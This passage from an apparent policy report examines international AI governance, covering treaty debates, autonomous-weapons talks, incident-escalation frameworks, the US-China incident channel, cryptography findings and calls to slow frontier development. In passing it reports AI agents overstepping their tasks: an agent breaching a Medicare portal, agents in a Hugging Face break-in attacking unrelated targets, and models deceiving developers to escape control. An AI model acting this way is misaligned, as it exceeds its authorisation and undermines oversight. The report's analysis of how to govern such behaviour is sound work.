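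If duties could vary and each of the five countries did as much as it was willing to, the total would be 28. But a country that can choose its own duty has a reason to claim that it can manage only 1.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suggested starting with the most willing countries and admitting others later on terms the founders had set. European integration grew in roughly this way from six members in the 1950s. The method works best when outsiders strongly want to join. A club of AI regulators could offer its members shared test results or easier access to one another's markets, but it would have less to offer the United States, which already leads in AI.

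The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes a serious case for a UN-centred system that includes every country from the start. It was written by a group from the conference, an international organisation based in China, and its foreign advisers. It argues that AI risks cross every border, so one country's rules can't contain them, and that countries left out of the process have little reason to follow the results. It also cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Growing press interest probably explains part of that rise, since the monitor that recorded the incidents draws on news reports, but the argument about borders doesn't depend on these figures. But a system that includes every country needs terms that all of them will accept, and the talks on autonomous weapons show how long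 that can take.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets with little or no human control. Governments have discussed them since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. The treaty's 128 parties customarily decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

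On 21 November 2026, after five days of meetings, the parties agreed to start developing an international instrument. A group of government experts has two years to draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

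About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to some formal meetings being cancelled, and negotiators spent hours on a few words. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop".

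A month earlier, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate, so lack of support was not the obstacle. Majority rule would have given the campaigners their mandate, but the countries that make many of the weapons could then have ignored any resulting agreement.

Some observers and former military officials want governments to consider a new process outside the present framework. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs did this when they gave up on consensus talks and wrote their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. Both treaties are strict, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel have joined neither.

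If the experts finish on time, their draft will come 15 years after discussions began. A new protocol would then need the consent of 20 countries and another six months to take effect. The transformer design that language models use was invented four years after the talks began.

AI agreements don't always take this long. Negotiators finished the Council of Europe's Convention in about two years, but they left out national defence, which is the whole subject of the weapons talks. Talks seem to slow down when a military power has something to lose and can also block an agreement. Limits on frontier AI would give military powers something to lose, and the United States or China could block them in any forum it joined on equal terms.

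### Are treaties worth the effort?

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States should not accept any binding limits. Keegan McBride is a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank. They think AI will bring large benefits in medicine, science and defence, and that American leadership will spread those benefits more safely than Chinese leadership would.

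Several of McBride and Thierer's objections apply to almost any demanding treaty. People within a single country disagree about what makes an AI system safe or fair, so countries with different political values will find it even harder to agree. A rule on what models may output could conflict with the American constitution's protection of free speech. McBride and Thierer also expect governments and companies to refuse inspectors the access they need, and authoritarian governments to cheat while the United States complies.

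American companies, courts and journalists would make it hard for the US government to break a treaty quietly, and China has few comparable checks. A treaty that places the same duties on both countries could therefore restrain the United States more. This is a good argument against an agreement that nobody can verify, but a weaker one against limits on large data centres, which are easier to verify.

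Some of the evidence has since changed. McBride and Thierer pointed out that companies had refused to give the first AI safety institutes early access to their models, but the United States and Britain now have arrangements for testing models before release. They also noted that China had refused to endorse even a non-binding blueprint for military AI at a 2024 conference. The United States also declined at the next conference in that series, in February 2026, so refusal no longer distinguishes illiberal governments from liberal ones.

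They also say that dialogue on AI safety is wise, and object specifically to "formally binding constraints". A duty to warn a foreign government about a runaway agent would constrain American developers very little.

Supporters of voluntary agreements share these doubts about binding rules but draw a more hopeful conclusion. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal make the general argument in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). Soft law (rules that are not fully binding) is quicker to agree and lets governments keep more of their independence. When governments don't yet know how a strict rule would affect them, a looser one lets them find out before they commit. Soft law can also establish a common vocabulary and get officials used to working together, which makes a later treaty easier to write.

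The agreements to protect the ozone layer are the standard example of successful international cooperation. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added trade restrictions and binding cuts in the chemicals that were destroying the layer. But companies could develop substitutes for those chemicals, and substitution is hardly an option with frontier AI.

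At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which gave legislators a tested model to copy. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Ministers at the same summit promised shared risk thresholds but did not follow through. Publishing a framework is a small burden for a company, and the leading companies already had similar practices, whereas a shared threshold might one day stop a government's own developers from releasing a product.

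Voluntary groundwork is therefore more likely to lead to binding rules where those rules would impose little burden. Scholefield and colleagues would go much further and give the network of institutes the power to pause dangerous development. Nothing the network has done so far suggests that its members are ready to give it that power.

A duty to report incidents is a more realistic next step. The Convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. An amendment would need every party's acceptance, but a separate protocol could bind only the countries that joined it. It could replace the current duty to exchange information "as appropriate" with a deadline in days and a list of offices to call.

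## Warning other countries about AI incidents

A deadline and a list of offices would settle only part of how one country warns another. For a warning to help, a company has to notice the incident and tell its government, the government has to judge how serious it is and warn the countries it may affect, and officials in those countries have to act. If each of these five steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 59% of incidents would lead to useful action.

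Warnings often fail at the first step, when someone has to report the danger. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that before most kinds of AI incident do harm, almost nobody except the developer can see the danger, and the developer has the least incentive to report it. The developer is also poorly placed to judge how much harm will follow. It may see a model helping someone make a poison and never learn what happened next, while the hospital that treats the victims doesn't know AI was involved.

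A company may report an incident promptly to a government that has nobody able to interpret the report. Officials who understand it may still prefer to keep quiet, because a warning can embarrass an important company or reveal what an unreleased model can do. A warning may also be too vague to act on, or go to the wrong inbox, as OpenAI's email to Australia did.

### Deciding which incidents deserve a warning

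Officials who receive a stream of trivial warnings will start to ignore them, so governments need a rule for choosing which incidents to pass on. Gomez and colleagues drew one up from reporting systems in health, finance, aviation and other fields, and compared it with AI regulation as it stood in April 2026. Their rule has eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order.

| Criterion | Question for the assessor |
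|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help to cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as some do for military uses? |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together. |
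| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident expose a weakness that other systems or countries share? |

An incident is escalated if it meets any of the immediate triggers or causes severe harm that spreads across borders. Escalation means that countries need to coordinate their response. Near misses and milder cross-border incidents lead to an alert, which means that sharing information or lending expertise would be worthwhile. The framework discards all other incidents.

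Gomez and colleagues examined ten documented incidents to determine which criterion, if any, would have led to a warning in each case, and on what evidence. They also varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the answer changed. In their analysis, five incidents led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no international response.

The framework worked best on sudden, serious events in which AI played an obvious part. Hackers linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries, and this case went straight to escalation. One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database and found 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work much like passwords. Little harm had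 occurred, but a criminal could have caused a great deal.

Harm that builds up from many small events was harder to assess. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, some of them children. OpenAI had estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Each case scored level 3 on the severity scale in several categories of harm but did not reach level 4 in any, and the scale has no rule for combining categories. Both cases escalated because the assessors grouped the small harms and judged the total severe, but other assessors might disagree.

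One discarded case was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Indian authorities had broken it up, but nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. AI help with a biological or chemical weapon is an immediate trigger, but doubt about AI's role can end the assessment two steps before that trigger is considered. A framework meant to give warning before harm occurs should probably allow a provisional alert in such a case.

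The framework's own designers assessed only ten incidents, so the exercise can't show how often the framework would miss something in real use. It is more persuasive as a criticism of existing law. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which covers frontier developers, both rely mostly on harm that has already occurred. SB 53 treats leaked weights as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. Gomez and colleagues found only one trigger in the two laws that clearly requires no confirmed harm, which is SB 53's provision for a model that deceives its developer to escape control.

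Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 makes companies add up related incidents, although EU rules for banks and other financial firms already do. The AI Act requires developers to report infringements of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which they can hardly detect from their own data. SB 53's thresholds are measurable but high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's financial rules use thresholds that are measurable and fairly low, such as 100,000 affected clients or a failure that lasts more than 24 hours.

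For ongoing harm, such as psychological harm from chatbots, Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting unusual rises in the rate. Banks do this with fraud, raising the alarm only when losses exceed their normal level. Developers would first have to agree on what to count, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently publish figures on overlapping but different kinds of harm.

The Medicare breach would probably have counted as a loss of developer control, or at least a near miss, so it would have led to a warning even though it did little damage.

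### Three older warning systems

Governments have faced the same problem with radiation, disease and nuclear missiles. The table compares the rules they adopted for each.

| | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005) | US-Soviet agreements (1963 and 1971) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for another country's safety | Any case of four listed diseases, or an event that meets two of four tests | 1963: none. 1971: a possible accidental detonation, unidentified objects on warning systems, or certain missile launches |
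| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess an event, then 24 hours to notify | Immediately, or in advance for planned launches |
| Who receives the warning | Countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency | The World Health Organization (WHO) | The other government |
| Record | Few tests; at least one release that no country admitted | Many notifications, but some late or incomplete | Leaders used the line in several crises; most messages remain secret |

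The nuclear convention followed the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, when the Soviet Union kept silent until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals in Russia. Russia denied responsibility, and no government ever reported an accident. The duty to notify may not have applied, because the radiation was too weak to endanger people in other countries, but the country where a release occurs decides whether it must notify others.

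The health rules leave less to a government's discretion. Governments must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For anything else, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, they must report the event, even if nobody knows the cause. An AI version of this rule would have kept the ricin case open.

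Precise deadlines haven't guaranteed that countries answer promptly. The WHO learned of the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours. Countries that report quickly can be penalized for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. A government that expected similar treatment for reporting an AI incident would have a reason to wait.

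The two US-Soviet agreements had the narrower purpose of stopping either side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, writes that Soviet diplomats in Washington had been sending urgent messages by telegraph runner. The 1963 agreement set up a direct teletype link but did not require either side to use it. The leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The 1971 agreement added a duty to report certain nuclear accidents and recommended using the link for urgent messages.

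Under the agreement, that duty covered unidentified objects on warning systems, but it is debatable whether it covered attacks that a computer showed by mistake. In November 1979, a computer at the US air defence command wrongly showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter in alarm after the mistake had become public.

Of the three, the health model is the most useful for AI because it combines automatic triggers, a way to judge unfamiliar events and deadlines measured in hours. But those deadlines start only when national authorities learn of an event, so the model would not have made OpenAI report the Medicare breach any sooner. Governments would first have to require their own companies to report incidents. Other countries are also less able to detect AI incidents themselves. Radiation drifts over foreign monitoring stations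 and foreign hospitals treat sick travellers, but an AI agent that breaks into a system may leave traces that only its developer can recognise.

Proposals for a rapid response network address the last two steps of the chain. Each country would keep a technical team on call day and night. The team would have the authority to ask developers and network operators to shut systems down, and the contacts to get records from abroad. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001) already requires its parties, including the United States and Australia, to maintain round-the-clock contact points for criminal investigations. But those contact points serve governments, and in the Medicare case the sender was a company. China has not joined the convention.

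### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An AI incident between the United States and China could be mistaken for an attack, which is the danger the 1971 agreement was meant to reduce. In an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche observed that if an American AI agent got into Chinese infrastructure by accident, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that it wasn't an attack.

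The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the American technical experts and a Chinese delegation that included political and foreign policy officials. The difference reflected each side's aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks largely as part of a wider effort to steady relations, while the United States saw them as a specialised way to manage risk.

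Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the Geneva channel between the United States and China modest. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended when the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks on AI.

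Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first meeting took place in the United States that September, as part of regular trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it. Placing AI within the trade talks gives it a regular slot in meetings that both governments value, but it also means a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the safety work.

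Later that month the two presidents met in Washington and agreed on a continuing dialogue about risks and benefits, and on a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House released the terms late on a Friday night. According to the White House, the two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI. This has been the US government's official term for AI since that month, and it does not imply a system beyond human ability. China's foreign ministry described the same dialogue and channel but kept the term AI.

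*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Bessent gave a fuller description on 10 November. The channel would let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents. Bessent expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. The aim was to prevent misunderstandings, and Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

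Neither government has publicly defined an incident, set a deadline, or said what a message must contain and who will answer at each end. American experts interviewed by VOA had different ideas about what would trigger a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Triolo's test would produce many more messages, most of them about minor events, but it would give officials practice before a crisis.

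Triolo added that both countries would need to make their own companies report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on when to notify each other. The channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, and how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly. A workable channel may therefore need separate routes for engineers and presidents.

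It is not publicly clear whether the dialogue's next session took place. The September agreement called for one by November, and the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed on the Chinese news site Caixin that the session discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By early December neither side had published an agenda or a result.

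Establishing a channel doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. The United States and China have had a line between their leaders since 1998 and a military telephone link since 2008. Ruhl notes that in 2020 American officials reportedly used the military link to reassure China, which feared a surprise attack. But he writes that China has a history of ignoring such lines in a crisis, including when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore recommends that the two governments make a habit of talking before a crisis occurs.

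The armed forces have begun to do so. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss that work, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it. An AI channel could easily take longer, because AI agents are far less familiar than ships and aircraft.

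### An unwritten understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes the agreement in two ways. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human. Only the second version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had approved the operation.

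According to VOA, no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. China's account is more cautious. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, a call that could apply to any kind of AI. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

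The Shenzhen understanding would cover much more than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, which makes it harder to apply. A decision to use nuclear weapons is rare and easy to recognise, while conventional forces make thousands of smaller decisions, and software already helps with many of them by sorting drone images or ranking threats. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found no public explanation from either government of how the arrangement would work or be monitored. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person would then formally approve each attack but have little real influence over it.

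Even a vague understanding can help in a crisis if it gives one side grounds to ask whether a person ordered an attack. The incident channel would be an obvious place to ask, but neither government has said that it covers military systems.

### What China has prepared at home

China has started to build the domestic reporting that Triolo considers necessary. Its national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI among the risks officials should prepare for. Since November 2025, national rules on cybersecurity incidents have given operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a fairly serious incident, and most other network operators four hours. China's cybersecurity standards committee has also published guidance on how companies that offer generative AI should grade and respond to incidents.

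These deadlines are much shorter than the three days the health regulations allow. However, the cybersecurity rules mainly concern attacks on an operator's own systems and failures within them, so a Chinese developer might not have to report that its agent had entered a foreign network. The reports go to Chinese authorities, who have no general duty to share them with other countries. Beijing could therefore learn of an incident quickly while the affected country remained unaware of it.

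### What rivals can tell each other

A government may worry that a detailed warning will teach its rival something useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines this problem for joint research. The paper assesses whether work on a topic would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by tampering with shared software. It finds that two areas may be suitable for cooperation: methods of verifying what an AI system or its developer is doing, and shared protocols, such as common procedures for handling incidents.

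Chinese researchers have proposed a similar list. One of them, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends cooperating on narrow topics where the two countries' interests overlap. Her suggestions include common terminology, joint or parallel exercises, technical exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about incidents. She also warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

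Testing is the most delicate item on the list, and Bessent expects to discuss it. Two governments can compare how they organise tests, or how long before release they run the tests, without much risk, but sharing the questions and techniques that draw out a dangerous ability is riskier.

Most incident warnings can avoid this problem. A country whose network an agent has entered needs to know when the agent got in, which systems it reached, what traces to look for and whom to ask to stop it. The country doesn't need the agent's weights or to know how the developer trained it. The problem is harder to avoid when the danger is a piece of knowledge, such as a way to break a widely used encryption method.

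### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Such a case arose within weeks of the Shenzhen meeting. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before telling the public, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). The US government briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

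On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies made their announcement on 5 December without naming any algorithms or disclosing their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards. Both companies brought forward their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

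Every step of the chain worked here, at least as far as Britain. The companies knew what they had found, experts could check it, and the two governments already routinely share secrets about codes. The United States also had a strong interest in acting, because its own networks use the same kinds of cryptography. Few of these conditions held when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, and the United States has no comparable relationship with China.

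The public record does not show when the companies told the US government, or which governments besides Britain's received a private briefing. Secrecy was reasonable, because a full description could have let others exploit the weaknesses before anyone had replaced the algorithms. But the useful part of the warning is the advice to change to the newer standards sooner, which any government, including China's, can follow and which reveals very little about the method.

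## Why the United States government resists international AI rules

The US government chose to brief Britain about the weaknesses in cryptography, though no AI agreement required it to. The Trump administration wants to keep making decisions like this one itself. Its officials have defended that position since 2025, and their arguments are stronger than their slogans suggest.

### The case against global rules

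The administration set out its position most fully in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces much of the text. The administration wrote that the United States led the world in data centres, computing hardware and models. It wanted to turn that lead into "an enduring global alliance" and to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". This complaint is about adversaries getting the technology without investing in it, which is different from free riding on safety.

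The administration expects a lead in AI to bring security as well as money. It predicted in the plan's introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments from its researchers, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China took the lead, "Nothing else would matter." Analysts disagree about whether a lead would be decisive, but officials who think it would be will see any rule that slows American developers as a danger in itself.

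The administration also distrusts the bodies that would write the rules. In the plan, it complained that too many efforts by the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and several other bodies promoted burdensome regulations or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values. It added that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The complaint about vagueness is fair, since the G7's code sets no deadline for reporting an incident, though a vague code also places very little burden on American companies.

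Suspicion of China extends beyond Trump's supporters. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, wrote before the May 2026 summit that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He said that in earlier exchanges the American experts had focused on safety and the Chinese side on export controls, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). If that is how China approaches two-way talks, American officials have some reason to expect the same in a larger forum.

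Officials also argue that the government already has the powers it needs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, listed these powers for the UN Security Council in September 2026: testing new models with leading developers, clearing houses that coordinate fixes for software flaws, and law enforcement tools against harmful uses. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he added that the American people's representatives would regulate on their behalf, and that other governments should do the same for their own people. This is an argument about democracy as well as speed, because American voters could not remove a global regulator the way they can remove a Congress that regulates badly.

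The administration offers partnership with American industry as an alternative. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, criticised the UN for encouraging every country to build its own computers, data and models, which he said duplicates technology that already exists elsewhere (Helberg, *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, 2026). Two days later he presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit in Washington and urged governments to pursue "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs (Prokerala, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

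The administration does support some international rules. In the Action Plan, it wanted allies to adopt American export controls and stop selling restricted technology to adversaries. It proposed to pressure allies that refused by using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. It also preferred to agree on controls with groups of countries rather than rely only on multilateral treaty bodies. It therefore objects to rules that would bind American developers, particularly when many other governments help set them.

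The plan covers AI preparedness at home, including a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security and changes to federal agencies' playbooks for cyber incidents. But neither the part on incident response nor the part on diplomacy commits the government to warning other countries.

### From a "globalist scheme" to "joint guardrails"

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle the growth of a technology he called bigger than the industrial revolution, and he compared people who warn about AI to those who had warned about global warming. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, points out that his claims about the climate were false and that he has twice taken the United States out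 of the Paris Agreement. The withdrawals show that his hostility to international oversight is older than his interest in AI.

More than 20 national leaders had just called for binding safety measures. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* noted that China, like the United States, hadn't signed their call.

The next day, France chaired a Security Council session on AI, and the heads of two of the leading American developers asked for much of what Trump had rejected. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing, stronger verification, and international mechanisms for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety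 rules* (2026).

Kratsios replied for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance structures. He accepted international dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. Verification might well need a new structure, but incident reporting could begin without a global regulator, using an agreed deadline and a list of offices.

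China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opportunity to sound more cooperative, calling for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he also warned against forming a "clique" in technology and forcing other countries to take sides. He recommended open-source models, China's own approach.

American statements about China have been less rigid than those about the UN. The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reported that Kratsios told an audience in New Delhi in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Yet in May, after meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing, Trump said the two had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Bessent said the United States could hold such talks "because we are in the lead". The incident channel followed in September, two days after the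 speech about the globalist scheme.

The contrast between Trump's opposition to global AI rules and his openness to working with China on safeguards was sharpest in November. On the 19th, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" but in need of careful management, and said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). A day later in Washington, he told reporters that the technology "may be too super", so he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

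The two statements are compatible if the objection is mainly to who makes the rules. In a deal between two presidents, Trump can refuse any term he dislikes, and no permanent staff will interpret the text after he signs it. He also had reasons to soften his tone at home, where technology outages had been growing and had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

### Developers who want a slower pace

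Ten days before the UN speech, Amodei (2026) had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that in the break-in at Hugging Face, a group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

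Amodei proposed a plan in three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, including waivers from antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

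He was asking for slower progress, not a halt to training. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make models safer. In his view, coordination would let companies take that time without losing their commercial position or the American lead.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right (Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026)). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed and called the fears overblown. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a warning that people might lose control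 of systems far more capable than themselves.

Competition can make it hard for companies to unilaterally adopt the limits they request. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reported that Joe Benton, a former member of Anthropic's safety staff, described this difficulty when he announced his departure. He wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race, in which less careful people take the place of any company that stops. Companies in one country face the same prisoner's dilemma as countries do, on a smaller scale, except that their government could impose the same rule on all of them.

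Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and called the opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

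Half a century ago, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, often because it keeps competitors out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A slowdown could preserve its lead. But the same motive can't explain Altman's support, since on Karpf's account OpenAI was losing to Anthropic. Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't police itself, which is a reason for public rules and doesn't support Trump's preference for none.

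The proposal is also awkward in its treatment of China. The New Indian Express observes that Amodei wants the United States to slow down while widening its lead by restricting China's access to chips. It cites a model of a two-player race in which the weaker side stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times as calling Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep the country out of global governance.

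Amodei still supports both cooperation with China and export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) praised the US-China incident channel and supported "holding the line on export controls". He also wrote that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had since advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. So the administration has moved towards the companies' first request, which it can address domestically, while publicly rejecting global governance.

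### Who would pay for a slowdown

If the United States restrains its AI development, it takes losses for safety that other countries share. Those losses would also fall unevenly within the country. A slowdown would immediately hurt developers, chipmakers, data centre builders and their shareholders. The people who would benefit are spread across the world, and most of them would never know which accident they had avoided.

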